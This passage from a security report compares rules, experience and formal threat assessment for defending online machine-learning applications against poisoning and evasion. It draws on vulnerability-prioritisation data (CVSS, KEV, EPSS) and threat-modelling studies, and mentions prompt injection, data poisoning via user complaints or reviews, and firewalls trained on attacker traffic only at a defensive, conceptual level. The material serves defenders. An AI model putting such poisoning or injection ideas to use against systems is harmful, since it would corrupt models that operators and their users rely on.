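The method covers only evasion. An operator could test poisoning in a similar way by planting batches like those in the detection test described earlier, but each trial would need a new round of training. If training takes an hour, 1,000 trials would take about six weeks, whereas 1,000 evasion attempts might take an afternoon. With only 20 trials, five successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 49%. The 37.5% at which poisoning overtakes evasion in the invented marketplace is well inside that range.

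## Rules, experience and formal assessment compared

No published study appears to have had separate teams use a list, experience and formal assessment on the same online application, then compared how well they handled poisoning and evasion. The nearest study on machine learning compares three formal methods. The rest of the evidence comes from general security, mostly research on which software flaws to fix first, and applies to machine learning only by analogy.

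Organisations cannot repair every flaw. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, cite research at hundreds of companies where the median repair rate was 15.5% of open flaws a month. A team that follows rules can repair every flaw that scores above a cut-off on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. A team that relies on past incidents can use the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers have already exploited. The closest equivalent to formal assessment is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

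EPSS is the loosest match because it covers likelihood but not impact, and because its developers had 6.4 million dated records of attacks on 12,243 flaws. Nobody has such a record of false complaints or disguised reviews, so any success EPSS has may be due to its data rather than its formal method.

### Which threats each approach misses

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies three threat-modelling methods to one small German company's system, which uses language models to read customers' emails and attachments and to write market reports. One method, the AI-as-a-Service Framework, adds attacks on machine learning to STRIDE. Another, ADMIn, sorts attacks by whether they target datasets, models or inputs. The third, ThreatFinderAI, is a software tool that draws on public catalogues of AI attacks. The researchers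 compared each method's findings with OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language models, leaving out one entry that did not apply.

| Entry on OWASP's list | AI-as-a-Service Framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Found | Found | Found |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption (running up computing costs) | Found | Found | Found |
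| Supply chain, unsafe handling of outputs, excessive agency, leaked system prompts, misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

None of the three methods found more than four of the nine threats. All of them missed the supply chain, through which a poisoned model from another company would arrive.

The one difference between the methods depends on how the researchers matched threats to entries. The AI-as-a-Service Framework includes evasion, which is close to prompt injection, but the researchers did not count it as a match. Counting it would have given all three methods the same score.

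The company uses outside language models rather than developing its own, and the researchers count manipulated data in its workflow as data poisoning. Under this report's definitions, most of this manipulation is evasion, like planting a document in a knowledge base.

The study cannot show whether formal methods beat rules, because it measured them against OWASP's list. A team that copied out the list would have scored nine out of nine, and a method got no credit for finding a threat that the list omits.

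Controlled studies of STRIDE have similar findings but give less detail about machine learning. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015), Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students analyse a system and measured how many valid threats they found per hour, how many of their threats were wrong and how many they overlooked. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues summarise the result as STRIDE taking a lot of time and its users tending to overlook threats. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) measured productivity and precision but did not count overlooked threats, so it can't show which variant is safer to rely on.

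The best evidence on what working security staff overlook comes from New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. For *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018) trained 25 of its 67 employees in threat modelling. Each participant named the asset their work most depended on, listed its weak points and who could exploit them, and proposed defences. Until then the organisation had relied mainly on commercial products that met city and industry guidelines.

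Participants averaged 14.7 years of experience, yet 12 of the 25 said the exercise revealed something they had never considered. Together they proposed 147 measures, judging 33% to be new and another 31% to be improvements on existing defences. Over the next 120 days, multi-factor authentication kept attackers out of five privileged accounts, new sensors caught 541 intrusion attempts, and outside researchers the city invited to look for flaws found three in a public web server.

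The organisation had complied with the applicable standards but still lacked these measures. However, there was no control group, and the volunteers may have been the keenest staff. Multi-factor authentication is also common advice, so a better checklist would probably have prompted it too.

In software patching, researchers can count what each approach misses. Jacobs and colleagues, who developed EPSS, checked all the flaws known on 1 December 2022 to see which ones attackers tried to use in the next 30 days.

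| Strategy | Share of all flaws to repair | Share of attacked flaws it covers | Share of repairs that attackers tried to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity score of 9.1 or more (CVSS) | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| Known exploitation (KEV) | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
| Forecast (EPSS), at the same effort as CVSS | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |

The CVSS figures imply about a third fewer attacked flaws than the other rows do, so the rows cannot all describe the same set of flaws. Correcting this mismatch would not close the gap, which is too wide.

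Records of what attackers do are usually right about the flaws they include, but they include few. Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, found the same pattern in a different source by comparing flaws with Symantec's records of real attacks, using random samples matched to the attacked flaws by impact. Of the flaws in the national database with a medium or high severity score, 5% appeared in Symantec's records, against 1.4% of those with a low score. The share rose to 82% for flaws with a medium or high score that also appeared in attack kits sold on the black market. But those kits covered only 78 of the 1,277 flaws in Symantec's records, about 6%.

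Allodi and Massacci conclude that patching by severity alone reduces risk by only 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 61 when black-market evidence is added. Severity scores still had some value, since by the study's figures a flaw with a medium or high score was more than three times as likely to attract attacks as one with a low score.

EPSS does less well against an outside measure. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) reconstructed each flaw's scores 30 days after publication, selected the top 5% by CVSS and by EPSS, and counted how many of each group entered the KEV catalogue within the next 180 days. Among flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, 40 entered the catalogue, of which the EPSS group included 16 and the CVSS group five. For the first quarter of 2026, 11 entered, of which the EPSS group included three and the CVSS group four. New flaws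 have little attack history, which probably makes them harder to forecast than the mixture of old and new flaws in the 2022 test. The poisoning risk of a new application is more like that of new flaws than of the mixture.

A formal ranking of threats can underrate attacks that leave few traces. Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, collected 1,214 records of 333 attack techniques used by 44 hacker groups, malware families and campaigns. They put 42 techniques in the top tier, mainly because these were widespread, or both fairly common and hard to detect. No technique for scouting a target before an attack reached the top tier, and the researchers warn that this is because scouting leaves few traces, not because it is rare. Poisoning that goes unnoticed would be missing from such a ranking for the same reason.

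Rahi and colleagues extend the ranking to hospital AI systems, but their version does not show whether poisoning or evasion is the greater danger. They rank conventional techniques, such as stealing passwords, that could also give an intruder access to a model. They link some of these techniques to AI systems using 33 cross-references published by MITRE, and the rest by their own inferences.

### Whether two teams reach the same answer

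Two teams can follow the same numerical rule and still make mostly different choices. Suppose each has time to examine 1,919 flaws from 2025, or 5% of the total, and both pick the most severe. Only 241 flaws scored above 9.8, and 3,743 tied at 9.8 for the other 1,678 places. If one team took the oldest of the tied flaws and the other took the newest, their lists would share only the 241. Depending on how it broke the tie, a team could catch from three to nine of the 40 flaws that mattered.

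CVSS scores also vary by source. Martinuz and Ceravolo found that bodies other than the US National Vulnerability Database had supplied the scores for about 60% of flaws. When they ignored those scores, CVSS caught one flaw instead of five in 2025, and none instead of four in early 2026.

People who choose by experience tend to agree with colleagues who do the same job. In New York, 16 of 18 technicians named a digital tool, such as a firewall, as the asset that everything else depended on, while four of six support staff named assets such as relationships, funding or policies. Agreement within one department is weak evidence that the department is right. At a marketplace, moderators would probably think of fake reviews, while the engineers who run the training job are better placed to think of false complaints.

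Nobody seems to have measured whether separate teams doing formal assessments of machine learning reach the same ranking. The experts who weighted attacks for Bitton and colleagues agreed strongly, but they did not each draw their own diagram of the system, and the diagram can change the ranking.

### What each approach costs

Rules are easy to choose but can take a lot of work to follow. Jacobs and colleagues calculated that repairing every flaw with a severity score of 7 or more would cover 82% of attacked flaws but take about 110,000 repairs. Using EPSS to choose which flaws to repair would give the same coverage with fewer than 14,000. In machine learning, following a rule such as "use adversarial training" can also reduce accuracy.

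Formal assessment takes staff time at the start. In New York, each participant spent an hour in a class and an hour applying the method, which came to about 50 staff hours in total, not counting the instructor's time. The analysis took 37 minutes on average. That was too short for some participants, since two senior managers judged that nine of the 25 plans were not detailed enough to carry out. One participant who finished in 22 minutes said he would need much more time to develop his ideas.

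Software may reduce the effort. Of the three methods, only ThreatFinderAI has its own tool, and seven employees of the company that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied rated it best on every question, including effort. But they had only read a report about the methods. They also asked for templates, short training sessions and a link to their system for tracking tasks.

Relying on experience seems free until an expert leaves, because the organisation already pays its experts. EPSS is free to its users because companies with sensor networks share their data with its developers, but an operator worried about poisoning has to pay for its own evidence.

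### How fast each approach updates

A severity score describes the flaw itself, so it does not change when new attacks appear. It can also arrive late. Of the 2025 flaws, 17.6% had no usable CVSS score 30 days after publication, while all of them had an EPSS score. *ThreatLens* (2026) points out that attackers may exploit a flaw before anyone publishes its score.

Martinuz and Ceravolo follow one flaw, published on 19 December 2025, that shows how the three aids can change over time. Seven days after publication, its severity score was 9.9 and EPSS gave it a 3.5% chance of exploitation. By day 30, a different body had scored its severity at 8.8, which dropped it out of the top 5%, while the EPSS forecast had risen to 63.8%. CISA added it to the KEV catalogue on 11 March 2026, 82 days after publication. This is a single example, and the EPSS forecast does not always change first.

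A computer recalculates EPSS daily from new data, but a written assessment changes only when people repeat it. Before the New York exercise, participants had typically assessed risk only during audits and when the city first approved a system, and one said that compliance "is only as good as your last assessment." Thirty days after the exercise, seven of them were using the method to assess risk continually, but the study does not show how long they continued.

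Experience can be the fastest of the three. A moderator who notices a new style of fake review in the morning can limit new accounts by the afternoon. But this works only for attacks that staff notice, so experience should help an operator keep up with evasion more than with poisoning.

### Whether an outsider can check the reasoning

The healthcare ranking shows what an outsider can do with a published procedure. Rahi and colleagues put a technique in the top tier if it meets any of three conditions:

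- at least ten attackers use it;
- at least six use it, and it has no more than two listed sources of data for detecting it;
- it has a link to a known exploited flaw that ransomware gangs use.

The published figures cover 23 top-tier techniques, three of which meet none of the conditions for that tier. Web shells, for example, have nine users, six data sources and no link to a known exploited flaw. Some counts are also inconsistent, with 11 attackers using the Windows command shell in the text and 17 in the table. Readers can find these errors in a few minutes and ask for a correction, which they could not do if a hospital's security chief had ranked the same techniques from memory.

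EPSS is harder to inspect. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), its maintainers publish their general technique and results but not the data, model or source code. Martinuz and Ceravolo could still test it because an archive of daily scores lets anyone compare old forecasts with what happened next. An operator cannot yet test poisoning forecasts this way because too few outcomes are known, so it is more important that others can follow the reasoning behind them.

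Auditors like rules because an outsider can easily check whether an operator has followed them. However, lists of rules often leave out the reasons for each item, and an operator who follows a list correctly may still have the wrong defences.

### The best case for each approach

Rules don't require estimates, which is an advantage when nobody can make good ones. Dekker and Alevizos (2023), in *A threat-intelligence driven methodology to incorporate uncertainty in cyber risk analysis*, distinguish risk, where analysts can estimate likelihood and impact, from uncertainty, where they can't. Poisoning is often closer to uncertainty. A marketplace should keep old copies of its model whether the monthly chance of a false-complaint campaign is 1% or 16%.

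However, a rule relies on somebody else's estimates. Whoever chose 7 as the cut-off for repairs decided that tens of thousands of extra repairs were worth the effort. Dekker and Alevizos argue that generic lists of threats lead to generic conclusions. This matters little for low-effort measures that suit almost any system, but much more for defences that reduce accuracy.

The argument for using experience is that it catches what lists omit. Four participants in New York realised that their work depended on personal relationships with other agencies instead of written policies. Three pointed to old systems, some installed five decades earlier, whose designers never meant them to be connected to a network. A general catalogue could hardly have identified these particular relationships or machines.

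The participants in the New York study had worked in security for years, and they made some of their discoveries only during a structured exercise. People are also more likely to remember attacks that somebody noticed. The study is therefore better evidence for combining experience with a procedure than for relying on experience alone.

Formal assessment has the advantage of exposing its assumptions, so others can correct them. Readers could spot the errors in the healthcare tiers and in FRAME's impact formula only because the researchers published their methods.

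Real assessments often fall short of this. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, report that people who model threats usually leave their assumptions implicit. An analyst who assumes, without stating it, that only engineers can change the training data hides the retraining loop as much as an expert relying on memory does, and the resulting score may look more trustworthy than it is. An operator can reduce this problem by requiring a written list of assumptions, with the name of someone who can confirm each one. For the marketplace, the engineer who runs the weekly training job could quickly confirm whether complaints go into it.

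### Combining the three

The combined approach in the ISO/IEC guidelines uses a quick review of each system to decide whether it needs more than the baseline. Defenders already mix methods when they choose which flaws to repair, often using CVSS for severity together with EPSS for likelihood and other data (*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, 2026).

Martinuz and Ceravolo's figures allow a rough test of whether combining CVSS and EPSS helps. A team could examine every flaw in the top 5% of either system, or it could examine the top 10% of just one, which takes slightly more work.

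| Strategy | 2025: caught, of 40 | Early 2026: caught, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of both | 19 | 5 |
| Top 10% by severity (CVSS) | 9 | 5 |
| Top 10% by forecast (EPSS) | 20 | 3 |

The mixture was the best or nearly the best choice in both periods, while each single system did poorly in one of them. With a mixture, the team did not need to know in advance which system would do better. The numbers are small, and software flaws are only an analogy, but an operator choosing how to assess poisoning and evasion faces the same uncertainty.

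For online applications, the baseline should be cheap general measures, such as access controls and old copies of the model. Somebody has to check that these are in place, since New York had complied with its standards but left some privileged accounts unprotected. Staff from different jobs should then add to the baseline from experience, listing past attacks and worries separately before they compare notes, because colleagues in the same job tend to think of the same things.

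The quick look should consist of factual questions with yes-or-no answers, since two people are more likely to agree on a fact than on a rating. One "yes" to any of these should trigger a full assessment:

| Question | Reason |
|---|---|
| Does anything that outsiders write, click, rate or report reach the training data? | Any user can then attempt poisoning. |
| Could one successful attack injure somebody or cost more than the operator can absorb? | The average loss understates the danger. |
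| Can the model move money, run code or send messages without a person's approval? | One evasive input can then cause lasting harm. |
| Do many customers or firms depend on the same model or data feed? | One attack can harm all of them. |
| Would a proposed defence lower accuracy or turn away honest users? | The operator needs to know that the attack justifies the cost. |

Judged by these questions, a chatbot that uses a fixed model to answer queries about opening hours needs only the baseline. If the operator lets it issue refunds, it needs a full assessment, mainly of evasion. The marketplace needs a full assessment because reviews and complaints enter its training data. A webmail filter that learns from spam reports needs one for the same reason, even if its managers regard spam as a solved problem.

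The first question is the easiest to get wrong. Answering it requires tracing where each kind of training data comes from, not just checking who can open the file. The answer can be "yes" even for products that staff don't think of as machine learning. *WAPP* (2026) examines firewalls that use live traffic to learn which website requests to allow, and warns that "the training population becomes part of the attack surface." An attacker who sends malicious requests while the firewall is learning may train it to allow them.

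For many online applications, the answer to at least one question will be "yes", and an operator that runs dozens of them cannot assess them all at once. It can start with those where a successful attack would do the most harm, and limit each assessment to the part of the system that triggered it. For the refund chatbot, that might mean spending half a day working out who can send it text and how much money it can pay out.

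Nobody has tested these triggers. They are a judgement based on the evidence about access and severity, and an operator should add its own triggers. If an application that received only the baseline suffers an attack that a full assessment would have caught, the operator should change the questions as well as the application.

The operator should ask the questions again whenever an answer could have changed. The operator should also carry out a full assessment after an unexplained fall in quality, before the next retraining if possible, in case the cause is poisoning.
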